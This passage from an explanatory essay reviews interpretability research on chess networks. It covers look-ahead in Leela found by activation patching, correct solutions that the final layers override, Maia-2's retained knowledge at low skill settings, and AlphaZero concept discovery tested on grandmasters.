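| B (0, 0, 1, 0) plus the difference | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0, 0, 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B (0, 0, 1, 1) plus the difference | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 |

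Adding the direction makes both class B states count as class A, as we would expect if it represents a fork. But in the first state, the change comes entirely from unit 3, which is inactive for every natural input, so the experiment provides little evidence about how the network normally recognises class A.

Some unnatural states are harmless. A change along a direction that no later layer uses can't affect the output, and whether other changes matter depends on the claim the experiment is meant to support. Grant and colleagues recommend measuring how far the changed activations lie from natural ones, repeating the intervention in different contexts, and checking whether it switches on units that are normally inactive.

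Some unnatural states would be easy to recognise in AlphaZero, because its thresholds rule out negative values such as the −0.5 in the table. A combination of permitted values that no chess position produces would be harder to detect.

### Later moves in Leela's activations

AlphaZero's weights are unavailable, so this kind of evidence comes from Leela. Jenner and colleagues ran such experiments on a Leela transformer, without search, to test whether it represents moves that would come later in a line of play and whether those moves affect the move it chooses now.

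They count each player's turn as a separate move, so the solver of a puzzle makes the first and third moves and the opponent makes the second. In one example, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn takes it, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4.

The researchers started with 900,000 puzzles from the chess site Lichess, each with one winning line. They kept a puzzle only if a much smaller network gave each of the solver's moves a probability of at most 10%, while Leela gave each at least 50%. The smaller network also had to give the opponent's reply at least 50%, so that the line would be predictable. This left about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solves but simple rules of thumb are unlikely to solve.

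For each puzzle, the researchers generated variants by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving another piece. They chose a variant in which Leela gave the original solution a probability below 10% but the smaller network's preferences hardly changed. The smaller network had thus mostly missed the importance of the difference between the two positions.

They then ran Leela on the original position and copied in activations from the variant, one square and one layer at a time. In the early layers, copying the altered square's activations had the largest effect, because only that square differed in the input. In the last layers, copying those of the first move's destination square had the largest effect, because Leela's output stage reads that square directly.

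In the middle layers, the destination square of the third move became unusually important. Patching the activations on that square in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average. The largest effect among the 61 remaining squares in each puzzle averaged only 0.55. In the example, Leela's choice of knight to g6 depends on its activations at h4, where the rook will later give mate.

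This information has to reach g6 to influence the knight move. One route is L12H12, an attention head in layer 12. Patching it had a larger effect than patching any other head. Each head has 4,096 links, one for every ordered pair of squares, including each square paired with itself. In 29.8% of the puzzles, L12H12's strongest link carried information from the third move's destination to the first move's destination.

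In over 10% of the puzzles, setting the strength of that one link to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 18%. The network has about 1.5 million such links, so general damage to the network is an unlikely explanation.

Other heads connect squares in the pattern of a knight's, bishop's or rook's moves. When the third move was made by one of these pieces, the researchers blocked what the heads for that piece collected from the move's destination, except for the link to the square the piece came from. In 60% of the puzzles with more than three moves, this lowered the log odds by at least 1.5. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. Leela seems to partly compute what the piece could do after it arrived.

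Jenner and colleagues also trained a probe to find the third move's destination. For each square, the probe compares a short weighted summary of the activations there with one from the first move's destination. It was right in 92% of the puzzles, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random weights. Because the probe multiplies activations together, it is more powerful than a single weighted sum, so it is a slightly looser test of whether the information is explicit.

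The comparison with a random network shows that the probe's accuracy depends partly on what Leela learned in training. But the probe could be reading something simpler than a planned move, such as which squares would be good for an attacking rook. Patching doesn't rule this out, because it replaces all 768 numbers at a square and so can't show which of the information in them matters. A stricter test would change the activations only along the directions that the probe reads and check whether Leela's output changes as if a different third move were available.

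The choice of puzzles also limits the conclusion. In 83% of them, compared with 47% before the selection, the first two moves land on the same square, often because the solver sacrifices a piece and the opponent takes it. The effects are weaker in the other puzzles, where cutting the link from the third move's destination does less than cutting L12H12's other 4,095 links together. The experiments are good evidence that Leela looks ahead in some difficult positions, but they don't show how often it does in ordinary games.

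If AlphaZero's network looks ahead in a similar way, it may well store the information on other squares, because its output stage is different. It also has no attention heads, so the information must move between squares by other means.

### Longer lines and alternative moves

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) studied the same network with puzzles of up to seven moves, four by the solver and three by the opponent. It sorted the puzzles by which moves land on the same square. In a puzzle labelled 112, for example, the first two moves land on one square and the third lands on another.

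The fifth move's destination affected the choice of the first move in most types of five-move puzzle. How much it did so depended on the preceding moves:

| Third, fourth and fifth moves | Example label | Effect of patching the fifth move's destination |
|---|---|---|
| The opponent captures on the third move's square, and the solver moves elsewhere | 11223 | strong |
| All three land on different squares | 11234 | moderate |
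| The solver captures on the square of the opponent's fourth move | 11233 | weak |

The same differences appeared for the third move and, as far as the data allow, for the seventh. Head L12H12 also responded to these patterns wherever they occurred in the line. Cruz infers that Leela has learned general mechanisms instead of separate rules for each number of moves ahead. The seventh move seems close to the limit, since probes predicted its destination with low accuracy, though better than on a random network.

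Head L12H12 matters more in positions where the line ends in checkmate, and L12H17, another head in the same layer, matters more in other positions.

Probes could also read the opponent's second and fourth moves. But where these moves had squares not shared with other moves, patching those squares had no significant direct effect on Leela's choice, so there is no clear evidence that the network uses this information. It may still do so, because patching one square at a time can miss information that is spread over several squares or copied elsewhere. Another possible reason for the lack of effect, according to Jenner and colleagues, is that suppressing the opponent's best reply wouldn't make the solver's first move any worse.

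Jenner and colleagues examined only one line of play in each puzzle. Cruz therefore selected 609 puzzles in which Leela divides its probability about equally between two good first moves. Patching the destination of the third move in one line often made the first move of the other line more likely. A network that compared the two lines would behave this way, though Cruz says the experiments can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

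### Correct solutions that the last layers override

Leela sometimes computes the correct move in its middle layers but plays a different one. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* shows this by applying Leela's output stage to the activations after each layer, with the contributions of all later layers set to zero. This method, known as the logit lens, gives the moves the network would choose if its computation ended there. When the network plays the top move from a given layer, its Elo rating rises from 351 with no layers to about 1,000 in the middle of the network, 1,670 after the next-to-last layer and 2,268 at the end.

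The researchers call a puzzle forgotten if its solution was the top move after some earlier layer but not in the final output. Using the same selection criteria as Jenner and colleagues, they collected 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 puzzles that the network solved. They also required Leela to find the rest of the winning line once the earlier moves had been played.

The solutions to the forgotten puzzles are usually forcing. About 87% involve a sacrifice, and 46% end in checkmate. In 68% of cases the network instead selects a quiet move, one that neither captures nor gives check.

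With so many layers to examine, some intermediate solutions could be lucky guesses. But in 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, the solution is still the top move after the last layer's attention step, and only the layer's remaining step displaces it. The researchers also repeated the experiments of Jenner and colleagues on these puzzles and found that the look-ahead still works:

- Patching the third move's destination again has an unusually large effect in the middle and later layers.
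- Cutting the same single link in L12H12 lowers the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. In one mate in two, it reduces the probability from 5.8% to 1.0%.
- Probes predict the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles.

To find out what displaces the solutions, the researchers measured each layer's preferences with Stockfish 8's scores for concepts such as king safety. For every legal move m, they calculated how much the move would change a score, Δc(m), and averaged the changes using the layer's move probabilities, π(m):

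preference = Σ π(m) Δc(m).

If a layer assigns 70% probability to a move that improves king safety by 20 points and 30% to one that reduces it by 10, its preference for king safety is 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 10 = 11. The early and middle layers favour threats and attacks on the opponent's king. The later layers increasingly favour moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats.

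The researchers then steered the activations against these cautious preferences. The best intervention, in layer 13, reduced the influence of the opponent's threats on the network's output and recovered 71.7% of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the steered network solved 519 that the original network had failed, but failed 129 that the original had solved. Steering in random directions helped much less.

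This is good evidence that a preference for safe play contributes to the failures, but steering may do more than stop the network from overriding solutions it has already found. The steered network also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles for which no layer had found the solution. Puzzles often reward sacrifices and attacks, so a more aggressive network will solve more of them even if it had not found the answer before. The change also had half the magnitude of a typical set of activations in that layer, so it may have put the network in an unnatural state. The network evidently still functioned, since it solved more puzzles overall, but its computation may have differed from normal in other ways.

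The failures may have resulted from Leela's training goal, which is to match the results of a search, not to solve puzzles. To test this, the researchers ran this search on every forgotten puzzle. On average, the resulting training target gave the solution 93.1% of its weight, and its top move was correct in 99.4% of the puzzles. These positions probably never occurred in training, but if they had, training would have favoured the solution. A general preference for safe moves may work well in most games and still fail in these positions.

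In 77.5% of the forgotten puzzles, the next-to-last layer was closer to the training target than the final output. Although the last layer makes Leela play worse in these positions, it adds about 600 Elo points to the network's overall strength. The complete engine still finds the solutions with enough search, but it needs more search than it would with the next-to-last layer's move probabilities.

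In these puzzles, information about the later move is explicit, because a simple probe can read it. It also affects the output, because blocking it makes the correct first move less likely, but stronger influences decide the move. Harding's use criterion can therefore be met even when the network plays the wrong move, and a mistake is weak evidence that the network failed to represent the idea behind the right one. Leela's evaluations support this. In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, its value head rates the position after the solution above the position after the move the network plays.

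### Knowledge that a lower skill setting does not use

Maia-2, the network that predicts human moves, also shows a gap between what a probe can read from a network and what the network plays. Its input includes the players' ratings as well as the position. At a low rating setting, it predicts a weak player's move, including likely mistakes, but its weights are the same at every setting.

*Playing Dumb* examines more than a million positions in which Maia-2 makes a serious mistake at its lowest skill setting and finds the best move at higher ones. The researchers trained probes for 172 concepts, such as threats to particular pieces, at each of 11 settings. The probes averaged about 96% accuracy, and accuracy for a typical concept varied by only about 0.6 percentage points across settings. Probes trained at one setting also worked well at the others. The weaker moves therefore don't come from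 a loss of these concepts.

To test whether the activations at low settings could support better moves, the researchers retrained only the final output layer, which turns activations into move scores. They trained a separate version for each of 71 concepts. In another experiment, they left the weights unchanged and strengthened sparse features related to the relevant concept. The table gives the percentage of positions in which Maia-2 then chose the best move.

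| Rating setting | Original | Random features strengthened | Relevant features strengthened | Output layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1200 | 14.4 | 16.3 | 42.7 | 82.8 |
| 1200–1399 | 44.3 | 45.6 | 57.3 | 85.4 |
| 1800–1999 | 89.4 | 89.4 | 90.7 | 91.2 |

An output layer trained only on activations from the highest setting still reached 80.0% in the lowest group. Output layers trained for one concept did poorly on positions that involved others, which suggests that they had not simply become better at chess in general.

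The retrained output layers show that the low-setting activations contain enough information to choose much better moves, but not how Maia-2 normally produces the weaker ones. The skill setting acts inside the earlier blocks, while the original output layer is the same for every setting, so retraining that layer may compensate for a change in those blocks. Steering comes closer to testing the original network because it leaves the weights unchanged, but it closes less than half of the gap.

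Maia-2's mistakes also have a different cause from Leela's. Maia-2 learned to reproduce the moves of players at each level, so its training can reward a blunder at a low setting. Leela's training target, by contrast, would have favoured the solutions to its forgotten puzzles.

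## Concepts in AlphaZero that have no human name

A probe trained on labelled positions can find only the concepts that researchers think of testing. If AlphaZero's network represents something about chess that no player has named, nobody can write a program to label positions for it. Matrix factorisation needs no labels, but McGrath and colleagues still had to look at each factor's map and recognise a familiar idea in it.

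Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched for unfamiliar concepts and tried to teach them to world champions. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge that helps with some task and contains nothing irrelevant. This definition covers the idea behind a plan of several moves, as well as functions that assign a value to a position. They also assume that each concept corresponds to a sparse direction in the activations, a strong form of the linear representation hypothesis.

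### Directions from labelled positions

A static concept is one that a single position can show. To find its direction, the method looks for the vector v with the smallest total weight, Σ|vᵢ| (the L1 norm), that satisfies a list of constraints. Schut and colleagues give the example of requiring v · z ≥ 0 for every position known to contain the concept, where z is the position's activations. Lomasov and colleagues, who adapted the method, compare pairs of positions instead:

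v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻,

where z⁺ comes from a position with the concept and z⁻ from one without it.

Taken literally, both versions have a useless solution, a vector of zeros, which satisfies every constraint and has the smallest possible total weight. A working calculation therefore needs a further condition, such as requiring v · z⁺ to exceed v · z⁻ by at least 1.

Schut and colleagues used static concepts only to check the method. They report that the method finds good vectors for known concepts from little data. Lomasov and colleagues fitted concept vectors to a different chess network, and those vectors support this claim.

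### Directions from the search tree

In one of the study's examples, White's queen and rooks are well placed to attack Black's weakened king on f8. Most players would continue the attack by capturing on h5 with a rook (Rxh5). AlphaZero instead moves its queen to c1 (Qc1) so it can regroup its pieces on the other side of the board. This takes pressure off Black's king and gives Black time to respond, but according to Schut and colleagues, it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage. They describe the concept roughly as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board.

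The idea behind Qc1 lies in a sequence of moves, so they call it a dynamic concept. To find such concepts without labels, they use AlphaZero's search tree, which contains both the line of play that AlphaZero prefers and lines that it rates lower or visits less. The method then minimises Σ|vᵢ| subject to

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t ≤ T.

Here z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activations after t moves of the chosen line and a rejected line, respectively, and T is the length of the lines. If the chosen line starts with Qc1 and the rejected one with Rxh5, the activations' component along v must be at least as high after Qc1 as after Rxh5, and the same must hold after each later pair of moves.

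A plan can also succeed by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece, in which case the researchers reverse the inequality. When two lines have similar values and visit counts, AlphaZero may have chosen between them arbitrarily, so the researchers can leave such pairs out. If a concept matters only to the side carrying out the plan, they apply the constraint to every second position. This also avoids a complication from the input, which flips the board after each move. Poupart, who extended the idea of dynamic concepts to Leela, found that this flip can make a feature look different for White and for Black.

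As a small example of how the calculation finds a vector, suppose a layer has two units, the lines are two moves long and the margin is 1.

| Moves played | Chosen line | Rejected line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 2) | (1, 1) | (2, 1) |
| 2 | (2, 1) | (1, 1.5) | (1, −0.5) |

The vector (1, 0) separates the lines by 2 after the first move and by 1 after the second. Its total weight is 1, and every other vector that meets the margin has a larger total weight, so the method selects only the first unit.

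For real positions, Schut and colleagues add rejected lines that branch off later from the chosen line. These extra constraints rule out more vectors, so the remaining one is less likely to mix several ideas.

Finding a vector for one position is almost no evidence of a concept. With lines of ten moves and five branching points, there are at most 50 constraints on 16,384 weights. If the differences between the lines are linearly independent, some vector satisfies every constraint with a margin, and the smallest total weight can be reached with at most 50 nonzero weights. This is true however the network encodes its plans, so the sparseness comes from the method. A vector is interesting only if it also picks out other positions that have something in common.

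### Teaching the concept to another network

To favour ideas that AlphaZero learned late, Schut and colleagues searched for vectors in positions from its games where two versions of the network, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves. They expected many of these vectors to represent familiar concepts or to fit only one position, so they applied two filters.

The first filter tests whether another network can learn the concept from examples. For each vector v, the researchers collect prototypes, which are other positions where, at every step, AlphaZero's chosen line scores at least as high along v as a rejected line. The student is an earlier saved copy of AlphaZero's network, so it can already play chess. They choose the latest copy whose top move matches the final network's in fewer than 20% of the prototypes. They report that selecting students this way eliminated 97.6% of the concepts.

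The student then trains on some of the prototypes, learning to match the final network's move probabilities. The test measures how often the student and the final network choose the same top move on prototypes the student has not seen. For comparison, another student trains on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

Students trained on prototypes improved much more than students trained on random positions. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, they performed as well on the concept as AlphaZero would after 10,000 to 250,000 steps of ordinary training. The test positions were new, so memorising the answers can't explain the improvement.

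However, the students trained on prototypes also improved more on random test positions. This suggests that the prototypes were better training material in general, perhaps because the researchers had selected positions where the student usually disagreed with its teacher. Part of the improvement may therefore be unrelated to the concept. Training a student on the prototypes of one concept and testing it on those of another would help separate learning the concept from general improvement.

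The test also measures only the student's moves. A student could learn to find the right moves without developing the direction v in its own activations.

### Comparing AlphaZero's games with human games

The second filter is meant to remove concepts that already occur in human play, and it relies on a comparison the researchers had also used to choose which layers to search. They ran AlphaZero's network on 17,184 positions from its own games and 17,184 from grandmaster games, then calculated the rank of each set of activations, or the number of independent directions the set spans.

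| Layer | Rank, human games | Rank, AlphaZero's games | Largest possible rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 730 | 728 | 7,616 |
| 19 (end of the main stack) | 7,857 | 8,269 | 16,384 |
| 20 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| 21 | 86 | 88 | 256 |
| 23 (policy head) | 6,544 | 6,771 | 16,384 |

AlphaZero's games span 412 more directions than human games in layer 19 and 227 more in layer 23, so the researchers searched those two layers. They treat rank, the number of directions spanned, as an informal proxy for the number of concepts. The proxy is loose because a network can store more concepts than it has dimensions, and one concept can occupy several dimensions.

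AlphaZero's games have a slightly lower rank at the input, so Schut and colleagues infer that a greater variety of positions does not explain their higher rank later in the network. But new combinations of familiar features can leave the input rank unchanged. Let a and b record whether each of two bishops is on a light square, and let h be 1 only when both are. If a collection has no positions with both bishops on light squares, (a, b) and (a, b, h) both have rank 2. Adding such positions leaves the input rank at 2 but raises the later rank to 3. AlphaZero's games might similarly span more directions because they combine known features in more ways.

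For each concept vector, the novelty score compares how well the two sets of games can reconstruct it:

novelty = min ‖v − Σ βᵢuᵢʰ‖² − min ‖v − Σ γᵢuᵢᵃ‖².

The uᵢʰ are perpendicular directions derived from the activations for human games, and the uᵢᵃ are derived the same way for AlphaZero's games. Each sum uses k of these directions, with the coefficients β and γ that give the smallest error. For example, let v be (0.6, 0.8) and k be 1. If the human direction is (1, 0) and AlphaZero's is (0, 1), the errors are 0.64 and 0.36, and the novelty score is the difference, 0.28.

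The researchers kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games gave the smaller error for every k they tried. This removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the teaching filter. At these rates, the teaching filter would leave 240 of 10,000 initial vectors, and the second filter would leave about 175.

The score is a weak test of whether a concept is new to people. Both sets of directions come from AlphaZero's network, and the human set reflects what happens in grandmaster games rather than what grandmasters know. A well-known idea that opponents usually prevent could therefore look new. The candidate vectors also came from AlphaZero's games, which may favour the directions derived from those games. Scoring vectors found in human games in the same way would show how large this advantage is.

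### Four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues then tested whether four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, could learn the concepts. Each player first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's lines of play, and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers assigned puzzles to the first and last phases at random and never told the players which concept a puzzle belonged to. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

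| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four players improved. Of the 13 concepts, scores rose for eight, stayed the same for three and fell for two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept (standard error 0.12), which the paper calls statistically significant.

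That standard error appears to be too small. With eight rises, three ties and two falls adding up to 11 more correct answers, the standard error across concepts is at least 0.32, so the gain would be significant at about the 2% level at best. A simpler test that counts only rises and falls gives weaker evidence. If rises and falls were equally likely, at least eight of the ten changes would be rises about 5% of the time.

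A larger problem is that all four players received the same teaching, so there was no control group. The players may have learned to look for counterintuitive moves in general, which would raise their scores even if they hadn't grasped the specific concepts. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, though they think such experienced players are less susceptible to it. They also mention overthinking and differences in puzzle difficulty, and describe the study as a proof of concept. A useful control would be a group of equally strong players who studied AlphaZero's moves in unrelated positions, like the second student in the network experiment.

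### New concepts or new combinations

The study's most detailed example suggests that AlphaZero's ideas may combine familiar ones. In an opening position where a grandmaster developed a bishop to e3, AlphaZero first plays the bishop to g5, provoking a black pawn to advance from h7 to h6, and then retreats it to e3. The resulting position differs from the grandmaster's only in the placement of that pawn. In one continuation, White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop and has the better position because the advanced pawn leaves Black's king vulnerable, whereas White would be losing if the pawn were still on h7.

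Provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen are both standard ideas, but the way AlphaZero combined them for a long-term advantage surprised the players. In another prototype of the same concept, AlphaZero moves its queen to d2, partly to prepare a pawn sacrifice in front of its own king. The grandmaster missed both ideas, but improved from solving none of this concept's four puzzles before the teaching to two of four afterwards.

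Schut and colleagues suggest that the concept uses tactical threats against weaknesses to achieve strategic aims, but they concede that it isn't immediately clear what the two positions have in common. In *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a Lichess discussion of an article, one reader also couldn't see how the queen move was related to the bishop move, and the article's author called the concept a mixture of easier ones.

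To describe the concept further, the researchers graphed its relationships with known concepts. The links depend on how strongly two concepts are related and how often they occur together. The new concept tends to lead to more space for White, and is less likely to follow when White already has a lot of space. It is also linked in both directions with recapturing pieces. These relationships help describe the concept but don't define it, since many different plans gain space.

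Schut and colleagues use "superhuman knowledge" to mean both knowledge that people lack and new ways of reasoning with existing knowledge. They observe that the discovered concepts often combine known ideas in ways that go against traditional principles, and speculate that AlphaZero and people differ mainly in when they treat an idea as relevant. Their examples fit that explanation better than the claim that AlphaZero found an entirely new element of chess.

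Geometry alone can't show whether a new vector represents a combination of known concepts. If the vector were a weighted sum of the vectors for known concepts, it would clearly be a combination of them, but a vector that isn't such a sum could still represent one. For example, a unit that is active only when White has more space and Black's king is weak combines two familiar facts, but no weighted sum of those facts can reproduce its output.

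### Explicit to a network and explicit to a person

The method can find only concepts represented as sparse, linear directions. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that AlphaZero may represent other concepts nonlinearly, and that one plan may be based on several concepts. Finding some useful directions therefore doesn't show that all of AlphaZero's knowledge takes this form. A sparse vector, like a sparse probe, is also not evidence of a local code.

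Poupart used a classifier to look for one direction in Leela for good plans in general, while Schut and colleagues looked for a separate direction in AlphaZero for each type of plan. The classifier's weak results therefore don't contradict the AlphaZero results.

If one of these directions does track a real concept, the concept is explicit in the network, in the sense that it can be read from the activations with a single weighted sum, but it may not be explicit to a person. The grandmaster who saw the queen move to d2 could explain afterwards that it stops a knight move, protects a pawn and prepares a later advance. These reasons explain one move in one position and don't give a rule for identifying the concept's other prototypes. A player may learn to find such moves from examples without being able to state what connects them. The player's knowledge of the concept is then tacit in Dennett's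 sense.
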